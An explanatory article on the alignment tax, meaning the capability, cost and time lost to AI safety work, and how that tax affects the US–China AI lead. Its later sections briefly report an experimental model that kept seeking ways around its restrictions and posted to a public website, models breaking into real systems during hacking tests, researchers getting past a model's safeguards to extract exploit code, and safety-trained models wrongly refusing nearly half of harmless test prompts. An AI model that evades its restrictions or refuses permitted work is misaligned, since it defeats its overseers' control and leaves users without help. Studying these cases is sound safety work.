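# The alignment tax and the US–China balance: when safety requirements cost one side its lead

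## What is an alignment tax, and what would make a commitment balance-neutral?

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra expense, delay or loss of performance that can come from making an AI system safe, compared with building the same system without the safety work. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what the people responsible for it want. The tax is a business problem for a single company, but it becomes a problem between governments when companies in two rival countries build the most capable systems and only one country requires its companies to bear the tax. American companies are some months ahead of Chinese companies, and many people in Washington worry that safety rules would give that lead away. Whether they would depends on whose companies bear the tax, how large it is, and what form it takes.

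### Where the term comes from

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and its popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky whose title, "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", already describes the cost as added development time. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level ability.) Christiano set out his version in "Current work in AI alignment", a 2019 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, published in April 2020.

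According to the EA Forum entry, he saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading a single company or by helping a group of companies accept it together. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the same term, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax alignment destroys everything useful about the system, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and no AI. They expect the actual tax to be somewhere in between.

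Christiano used the term fairly narrowly. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape*, described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety" and noted that Christiano's diagram applied it only to alignment, not to making a system competent. Shah also classed much of AI policy as improving society's ability to bear the tax. The term has since come to cover testing before release, and delay generally. This wider sense is more useful for comparing countries, because a government can order a company to wait but can't easily order it to discover a better algorithm.

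### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), written while he led safety work at OpenAI, gives the standard breakdown. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than its unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power, and wages for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a raw trained model aligned enough to release.

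Safety requirements for a delivery van can impose all three taxes. A speed limiter makes the van slower on the motorway, which is a performance tax. Crash testing takes up engineers' time and destroys prototypes, which is a development tax. The weeks that finished vans wait for approval are a time-to-deployment tax.

Two years before Leike, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had drawn similar distinctions based on how a system competes with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later. In the van example, the speed-limited van loses customers in a hurry, the more expensive van loses customers on a budget, and the late van arrives after fleet managers have signed with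 another supplier.

The two lists match almost exactly, except that a performance tax can also show up as a higher price. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power a model needs, while answering, to regain its original performance. If a model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (His post gives a tax of 40% for writing four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but by his own definition it should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.) A developer can therefore often choose whether a performance tax reaches customers as worse answers or as more expensive ones. "Performance tax" accordingly covers lower scores, more refusals, and slower or more expensive answers, while "time tax" covers later development and later release.

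The tax can also be negative. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on human feedback to follow instructions, and people preferred a small version's answers to those of the raw GPT-3 model, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Leike cautioned that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses the broader possibility that the benefits of alignment work could make up for the resources it uses.

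A mathematical definition arrived only recently, and it covers performance alone. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, observed that researchers had been using the term informally and measuring it as a difference in test scores before and after alignment. Inside a language model, whatever it is processing is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with very many dimensions. Young assumes that "safer" corresponds to one direction $v$ in that space, and that each capability corresponds to a direction of its own. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies among the capability directions:

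$\tau = \|P_C v\|^2$

When the tax rate $\tau$ is 0, a developer can make the model safer without changing its abilities, but at $\tau = 1$ every step toward safety also changes some ability. If training can shift the model by at most a distance $B$, the largest safety gain possible without losing capability is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, so even a tax rate of 0.25 still allows about 87% of the full gain. Young also shows that the tax has two parts, one that shrinks as models grow and one that remains because the data themselves tie safety to the ability in question.

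This assumes that safety is a direction, a convenient assumption that has been only partly tested. Also, because $\tau$ is a square, it has the same value whether an ability falls or rises as safety rises. It measures how entangled the two are, and the sign of the effect has to be checked separately.

Which of the taxes matters to a country depends on the kind of contest it is in. Kokotajlo illustrated this with three futures, which he did not offer as forecasts. In the first, a single project's AI improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. Almost all that matters there is who finishes first, so a rival system with twice the capability at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In the second, AI agents fill the world economy over several decades, and price and quality decide the outcome while dates hardly matter. In the third, powerful factions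 manoeuvre against each other for almost ten years, and the winner is whoever has the best AI advisers, almost regardless of price. Anyone who states the American lead in months is leaning toward the assumption that dates matter. That assumption may be right, but someone who expects the slow economic future should worry more about a permanent 10% price handicap than about one lost month.

### Why governments look at the gap

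In the same post, Leike wrote that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. Even a 10% performance tax, he added, might be too much where customers can switch easily. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he granted that the products differed in other ways too.

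Governments have another reason to watch the other side. Suppose a treaty would leave one country 10 points better off and its rival 15. Both gain, but the first country loses 5 points relative to its rival. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in the Open University's *China and the USA* course, wrote in 1979 that a government fears any split of the gains that gives its rival the larger share, because no higher authority will protect it if the rival turns its new strength against it. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) built an attack on liberal institutionalism around this concern. That school expects international institutions to help states cooperate even without a world government. Grieco argued that its members had misunderstood how strongly the lack of a world government discourages cooperation, and he noted that one of them openly assumed that states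 look only at their own returns. Later work narrowed the claim. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) used a simple game to link the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face, where earlier writers had attributed it to a difference in preferences. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two actors, but much less among many. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem. The dispute matters less for an AI contest between two countries, because that is the case in which Snidal also expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation.

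Two governments can agree that a safety rule would make both of them safer and still fail to adopt it, because one expects to end up further behind or less far ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the incentives to sign may be very sensitive to the size of the gap, and bases its analysis on an American lead of around seven months. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country that restrains itself alone is exposed to a rival that keeps advancing. When both restrain themselves, neither concedes progress to the other, although each still has a motive to cheat.

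### Neutral in wording, neutral in effect

A measure is balance-neutral if it leaves the capability gap between two countries about where it would have been without the measure, which may not be where it is today. If the follower was going to close two months of a seven-month lead anyway, a neutral rule leaves a five-month lead. Neutrality doesn't determine whether a rule is worthwhile. A neutral rule can be useless, and a government might reasonably give up a month of lead for a large cut in risk.

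A rule is neutral in wording if its text is the same for both sides, and neutral in effect if it leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose both countries require companies to hold any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for a month of pre-deployment evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities. If only the leader's companies train models that large, the rule delays only the leader's releases.

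A safety requirement can also slow the follower more than the leader. Leike reported that OpenAI's alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months the first time, and that a similar job took about three once the code and data were in place. If a law required that kind of work from everyone, a newcomer could lose three times as many months as an experienced company. But Leike also expected the existing methods to stop working on more capable models. The leader would then have to invent new methods, which the follower might be able to copy.

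A small piece of bookkeeping keeps these cases straight. It is this text's own device, not a published model, and the numbers fed into it are made up for illustration. Let the lead $L$ be the number of months since the leader had the capability the follower has now. Then

$\text{new lead} = L - c_{\text{leader}} + c_{\text{follower}}$

where each side's cost, in months, is

$c = d \times s \times o \times h$

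Here $d$ is the nominal delay written into the rule, $s$ is the share of that country's frontier work that the rule covers, $o$ is the share of the rule that its companies obey, and $h$ is the share of the delay that holds up research. The last factor can be small. If a company can train its next model while outsiders test the current one, a month's delay in release may delay its research by only a few days.

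Suppose a leader is six months ahead and a rule has a nominal delay of one month. The rule binds the leader fully but doesn't bind the follower, whose models fall below the threshold. The leader is delayed by $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$ month and the follower by $1 \times 0 \times 1 \times 1 = 0$ months, so the lead falls to five months. If the rule binds both equally, the lead stays at six months. The other rows below change one or two of the factors.

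| Case | Leader's cost (months) | Follower's cost (months) | New lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds the leader, misses the follower | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Binds both fully | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Covers both, but the follower's companies obey half of it | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Misses the follower, and the leader loses only a tenth of the month in research | 0.1 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Covers both, but the leader already tests in parallel and loses a fifth of the month | 0.2 | 1 | 6.8 |

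Identical wording equalizes only $d$. For the rule to be neutral in effect, the product $s \times o \times h$ must also be the same on both sides, and the text of a law does not guarantee that. The factors can offset one another. A rule that covers half of a country's work and is fully obeyed causes the same delay as one that covers all of it and is half obeyed. Most governments would tolerate losing one month of a six-month lead, but losing a month on each of six successive models, with the follower exempt throughout, would use up the whole lead.

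The formula counts months, so costs in money must first be converted into months. Gan's model offers one way to do this. It assumes that, at a given level of capability, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it. If a company moved a tenth of its research computing to safety work, its pace would drop by about 5%, a delay of roughly half a month over a year once the model's growth in computing power is included. A performance tax that affects only customers might not slow research at all, at least until lost sales begin to shrink the budget for the next model.

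The formula treats the follower as advancing on its own, but real followers also benefit from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results through publication, imitation, hiring or theft. When the leader slows down, there is less to copy, so the formula probably overstates how much of its lead the leader loses by delaying alone. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

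The formula also gives every month equal weight. Gan distinguishes the lead in calendar time from the capability gap, the difference in ability, and the two can diverge sharply when progress accelerates. In his scenario, going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the distance and three on the second. A rule that delays the leader by a month near the start counts the same as one that delays it by a month near the end, though on average a month in the second half covers five times as much ground.

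## How much capability do safety training and safeguards cost a model?

The performance tax is harder to measure than a delay, which can be counted in months and easily compared between countries. Published measurements range from a loss of 39 points on a hundred-point scale to a small gain, and much of that spread comes from how researchers trained the model and what they compared it with. The largest losses come from small open models after fairly crude retraining. In tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, safety training lowered the only reported ability score by 1.3 points.

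### Why safety training can lower ability

A language model's skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on an enormous body of text sets these numbers, and translation, arithmetic and general knowledge end up spread across the same ones. Safety training then adjusts them again using a much smaller set of examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, or pairs of answers that human raters have ranked. This second round doesn't reward the model for retaining other skills, such as French. If it changes weights that the model's French depended on, the French gets worse. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

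Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, express this through gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight, how much the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the error on safety examples and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of the error on some ordinary task. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$, and the error on the ordinary task changes by roughly

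$-\eta \langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$

where the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". A positive sum means that the safety step also helps the ordinary task, and a negative sum means that it does damage. Sun and colleagues don't claim that this explains the whole tax. They also list badly chosen data, objectives that miss what the developer wanted, poorly calibrated refusals and touchy benchmarks.

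The usual measure is a subtraction:

$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Phi$ for the score on a chosen set of tests. If a model scores 60 before safety training and 55 afterward, it has lost 5 points. The size of the loss depends on which tests the evaluator chooses and which version of the model they count as "before".

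### Preference training

When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model's scores fell on several tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. In RLHF, raters rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. OpenAI partly reversed the declines by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. Young cites the InstructGPT paper for "minimal regressions" on language tests.

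Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied the effect more systematically on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They first trained it to follow instructions and used that version as the baseline. Then, in repeated rounds of preference training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense question answering improved at first and declined only later, so a developer who stopped early would have measured a gain on that test and a loss on the others.

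They then tried a range of remedies, including stopping early, penalizing large changes to the weights, and restricting training to a small set of adjustments. Each saved some ability and gave up some of the preference gain. The best trade came from something almost embarrassingly simple, which was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$

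With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. Averaging beat a version of OpenAI's method, which mixes pretraining text into training, on two of three benchmarks. The researchers had used up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, but they suspect the sample was still too small, since it covered about 0.01% of the original text.

### Reasoning models

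The largest measured capability losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Their extra ability often comes with reduced safety. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as earlier models, so their developers then have to make them safer.

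In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability a model loses in that repair. They took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary chat model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and trained it on 1,000 safety examples in five passes. One data set, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal. The other, SafeChain, trains the model to reason at length before it responds. On eight high-end Nvidia chips, the training took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain.

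Ability is the average score on three tests: AIME24 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. The last two columns of the table show how far each average falls below two different baselines.

| Version | Average ability | Harmful score | Tax against the reasoning model | Tax against the chat model |
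|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 | – | 0 |
| Reasoning model, no safety training | 63.4 | 60.4 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | −15.6 |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 | 30.9 | 8.3 |

After SafeChain training, the model scored 7 points lower than the reasoning model it was built from, but almost 16 points higher than the chat model the developers started with. It also gives nearly twice as many harmful answers as that chat model. Huang and colleagues use the reasoning model as their baseline, which is the right choice for measuring how much capability the safety step removed. The chat model is the better baseline for judging whether a safety-trained model has fallen behind last year's product.

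DirectRefusal cut the harmful score almost to zero but left the model worse at mathematics and science than the chat model it came from. Its MATH500 score fell from 91.6 to 48.8. The loss seems to reflect a flaw in this training method more than an unavoidable cost of safety training, because the data taught the model to think briefly, and its advantage over the chat model came from thinking at length.

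Smaller differences are less reliable. AIME24 has 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three problems. The commonly used version of GPQA has 198 questions, and a model that gets about half of them right has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. A saturated test can miss a tax that a harder test would reveal.

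The outcome also varied when Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models, both built from the same chat model. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by one point for the model that had learned its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and its harmful score rose from 29.5 to 30.5, so it became less capable without becoming safer. SafeChain's examples also came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing.

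### Methods that reduce the loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed up on that guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the target model restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the restatements. If a restatement exceeded 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or included commentary about the task, they kept the original example.

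Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on four ability tests, using the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. The untouched model averaged 57.8. Ordinary training on three safety data sets lowered the average to 18.5, 40.7 and 21.1, while training on the restated versions lowered it to 48.7, 44.1 and 42.3. The drop with restated data was still large, at 9 to 16 points. Average safety stayed about the same on two of the data sets and fell from 99.5 to 96.3 on DirectRefusal. As few as ten safety examples were enough to bring out refusals, which suggests that the model could already refuse and mostly needed prompting.

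Some of the drop in these experiments probably comes from the model failing to deliver answers rather than forgetting them. After ordinary training on one data set, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where most questions offer ten options and blind guessing would score about 10%. A model that does worse than guessing may be refusing, using the wrong format, or running into the 5,000-token limit on its output. These failures are as useless to a customer as lost knowledge, but they should be much easier to fix.

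Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University developed orthogonal gradient projection, which estimates the directions in weight space that matter for general ability, using about 200 examples per direction, and removes the part of each safety training update that lies along them. If the safety gradient were $(3, 4)$ and the first axis were the only ability direction, the method would keep $(0, 4)$. The update would be a fifth shorter and, to a first approximation, would not affect that ability.

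On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on six non-safety tests fell by 5.1 points under ordinary training and by 1.9 with projection, at nearly the same level of safety. This average is more informative than the researchers' headline "average gain", which rises from 33.98% under ordinary training to 42.74% with projection. The headline number averages the relative changes on ten tests, including four that measure safety. Recomputing it from the individual scores shows that 31 of the 34 points under ordinary training come from a single safety test, on which the model went from 16.0 to 65.8. Of the 8.8 points that projection adds, 7.5 come from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions on which the model never got more than about 3% right. The researchers do warn readers to look at the individual scores.

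*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes safety and reasoning examples in the same training run and corrects a safety step only when it conflicts with reasoning. It also replaces the usual single safe-or-unsafe reward with four narrower ones, such as a check that the model's reasoning and final answer agree. The table shows the average loss of ability, in points, for all three methods. The tests differ from method to method, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

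| Method | Model | Loss with ordinary safety training | Loss with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Gradient projection | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Restated data (DirectRefusal) | s1.1-7B | 39.3 | 9.1 |
| Restated data (STAR-1) | s1.1-7B | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Restated data (R1-ACT) | s1.1-7B | 36.7 | 15.5 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.8 | 0.7 |
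| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.9 | −0.5 |

In the Tsinghua team's comparison, projection lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. In Leike's terms, the developer has replaced part of a performance tax with a development tax.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a much earlier intervention. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. On multiple-choice scenarios about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On scenarios for which the team had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. After the same later training, the model with the added documents averaged 0.45 on seven ability tests, compared with 0.49 for the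 model without them. Two variants that received the documents only near the end of pretraining scored 0.47.

A loss of four points in 49 is modest for that change in behavior, if the scenarios predict behavior at all. They may not, because choosing the good option out of two is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The loss also varied by test, and the model that saw the documents throughout training dropped 11 points on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, but none on following instructions. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so they don't know how much of the gap is due to chance.

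These methods are public, so they can lower the performance tax for both American and Chinese developers, provided both have the staff and computing power to apply them. Teams at Tsinghua, Zhejiang and Sun Yat-sen universities published three of the methods, and the Tsinghua team released its code.

### Do the small-model results carry over to frontier systems?

Most of these experiments used models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues describe their own models as well behind the frontier. An academic team that retrains a finished model for ten minutes also works quite differently from a company that spends months balancing safety data against mathematics, code and conversation.

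The DeepSeek-R1 result is the closest thing here to a direct test. The SAVeR² team trained the full model on 15,000 examples using 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell 1.3 points, from 86.63 to 85.29. The share of harmful questions it answered safely rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share in which its reasoning also identified the danger correctly rose from 38% to 73%. These safety gains are large relative to the drop in MMLU, but the team reported no other ability test on a model this size. MMLU is also fairly saturated, since all six models in the comparison scored between 83.6 and 87.8, and it doesn't measure long reasoning, where Huang and colleagues found the heaviest losses.

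OpenAI published a cleaner comparison for GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison themselves, because a finished model's published scores already reflect any capability lost to safety training, and the developer usually keeps the earlier version private. Ulurmak and Kurban add that developers use different safety protocols, attack budgets and judges, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

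In theory, the tax may be smaller in larger models, because one of the two parts Young identifies shrinks with size. That part arises because a small model has to represent too many concepts in too few dimensions, so unrelated abilities interfere with safety. Young's examples of the part that remains are persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which uses the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. If Young is right, a frontier model might show no loss on a general exam but a lasting loss in chemistry.

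The SAVeR² data allow a rough check of whether the tax shrinks as models grow, and the result isn't encouraging. STAR-1, one of the competing methods tested, lowered scores by 2.5 points on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 points at 7 billion and 4.7 points at 14 billion. Three sizes from one family can't refute the theory, especially since the stronger models started with higher scores and had more room to fall, but they don't support the idea that scale alone eliminates the tax.

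When safety training removes an ability from the public product, the developer may still have it. A refusal withholds an answer the model could otherwise give, and the company can keep a version without the refusals for its own researchers or its government. A government watching the US–China gap should worry instead about damage to general skill, because that affects every use of the model.

### What run-time safeguards cost

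Many developers also run safeguards alongside the finished model, usually smaller models called classifiers that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Classifiers don't change the main model's weights, so they can't erase anything it has learned, but they use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company described a successor that screens every exchange with a lightweight check and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic reported about 1% added computing for this system and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

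With an overhead of 23.7%, a service that ran on 10,000 chips needs 12,370 to handle the same requests at the same speed. If the company can't get more chips, its 10,000 will handle only about 81% of the old traffic. With an overhead of 1%, the service needs 100 more chips.

Whether this overhead affects the lead depends on where the chips for it come from. Suppose a company splits its chips equally between customers and research, can't buy more, and takes all the chips for the 23.7% overhead from research. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, its research pace would drop to $\sqrt{0.763} \approx 0.87$ of its previous level, a loss of about a month and a half per year before allowing for growth in computing power. With the 1% overhead, the loss would be about two days. The burden might have been worth arguing about in 2025, but it had nearly disappeared a year later, at least for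 this kind of safeguard at this company.

Wrongful refusals look much worse in laboratory tests. The SAVeR² team tested a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% after. When the team added harmless examples to the training mix, it refused 22.3%, with a safety score of 96 instead of 99. Real users seldom send such prompts, so these rates don't show what share of customers a model would annoy. The tests are good for comparing methods, but real traffic is a better guide to what refusals cost a business.

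### Can the tax be negative?

Safety training may also make a model more useful, as when people preferred the small InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. Anthropic found something similar in 2022 when it trained models of various sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models did worse on standard language tests after the training, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when given no worked examples and about the same when given some.

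Young's geometry shows how this could happen. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the direction of greater safety and the direction of greater ability. With the same limit $B$ on how far training can shift the model, a change in ability of $\Delta_C$ allows a safety gain of at most

$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$

An angle of 60 degrees gives the tax rate of 0.25 used earlier, at which a developer who held ability fixed got 87% of the full safety gain. A developer who lets ability improve by half of $B$ gets the full gain, so safety and ability improve together. At 120 degrees the tax rate is still 0.25, but getting the full safety gain lowers ability by half of $B$. This is a theoretical result, and Young reports no experiments that measure the angle in a real model.

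Some of the methods above would miss a negative tax if one existed. Gradient projection removes all the overlap between safety and ability, including the part that would have helped, whereas SAVeR² removes only the conflict. The SAVeR² paper also defines the safety tax so that it cannot be negative, although its own 14-billion-parameter model gained half a point.

Safety may also help a developer commercially. A bank or a hospital may refuse to buy a model that can be talked into leaking data or giving dangerous advice, so a safer model could win customers whose money would pay for the computing behind the next model. This is plausible for careful buyers, but there is less evidence for it than for the claim about test scores, and Leike's example of DALL·E 2 losing users to less restricted rivals is evidence against it.

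A large part of the dispute is about what counts as safety training. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions and to avoid harmful answers in the same process, and people may have liked it mostly because it followed instructions. A fair test would start with two identical models that both follow instructions well, train only one of them on safety examples, and compare their scores and their users' preferences. If the safer copy scored lower on hard tasks, or if users with a free choice preferred the other one, the alignment tax on that model would not be negative. Huang and colleagues ran something close to the score comparison, and the safer copies scored lower.

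Companies' behavior is also evidence about the tax. A developer that loosens its safeguards whenever competition intensifies presumably believes the tax is positive. If it were negative, the developer would keep its safeguards even when a rival dropped theirs, since removing them would only lose it business. A negative tax would also let a government require safety training without fearing for its lead, because the companies bound by the rule would pull ahead of those that weren't.

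## How much time do evaluations, pauses and restricted releases cost a developer?

A safety measure that delays a product by a month can set the developer's research back by a whole month if later work has to wait, or by almost nothing if that work can continue in the meantime.

The factor $h$ in the formula for the lead is the share of a delay that holds up research. Nobody has measured it directly. But during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or withheld several things on safety grounds and described most of them in public, so an outsider can at least work out which delays held up research.

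### What has to wait

Testing a model during training delays a developer least. From early August to mid-September 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of its o1 reasoning models from different stages of training. Training continued during those roughly six weeks, so the testing mainly used computing power and staff attention.

Testing can also continue after release. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested attacks on the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security holes and built an attack that worked about half the time. A rule that blocked release until such testing ended might have kept those flaws from reaching customers, but it would also have delayed the launch.

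When testing blocks a release, the developer loses sales and what it would have learned from users. It can still train its next model in the meantime.

When a company restricts internal use of its own model, training can continue, but staff who rely on the model for research lose its help. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused staff access to an experimental model that could work alone for very long periods, because the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. The company restored limited access several weeks before the post, after adding new tests and a monitor that could interrupt the model's work.

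A halt to training costs progress itself, at least on the run that stops. Even then, other runs may continue.

### How long does testing take?

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June 2026. We can't tell from this total how long the testing delayed the release, if at all, because fifty people can put in 2,000 hours in a single working week.

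On 7 August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and a White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold, which means roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI published its launch announcement on 3 September (Forlini, 2026), 27 days after the slowdown became public.

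The delay is harder to measure because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date before the slowdown. If it had planned to launch after 7 August, the delay was at most 27 days. The slowdown did bring stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests phrased to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing will probably take longer as models take on longer tasks. A developer with enough chips can run a thousand tests at once, but it can't shorten a test in which an agent works for a week. Suppose testers need five rounds, each starting after the company has fixed what the last one found. With one-hour tasks, the rounds fit into a few days, most of it spent on the fixes. With week-long tasks, they take at least five weeks. The problem is already more than hypothetical. OpenAI reported in July that its experimental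 model took an hour to find a weakness that let it post to a public website, and that the company's existing tests had missed that sort of behavior.

More time wouldn't necessarily have been enough, either. After its models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of such severe misbehavior, and that the most worrying behaviors remain hard to find before release. It has since added tests for them. The problem seems to have been the choice of tests more than the time spent testing. In a 2026 pilot, two independent AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026),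 the two groups had not verified the fixes. Verifying them would take another round of testing.

### Withheld and withdrawn models

In early April 2026, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Withholding a model reduces revenue and public feedback, but the company can still use the model itself, and imitators have less to copy. Withholding it could therefore cause almost no delay in the company's research.

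On Friday 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

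The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and the company did not mention a halt to training in either of its statements on the order. But the order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so the company may have lost some research help as well as sales.

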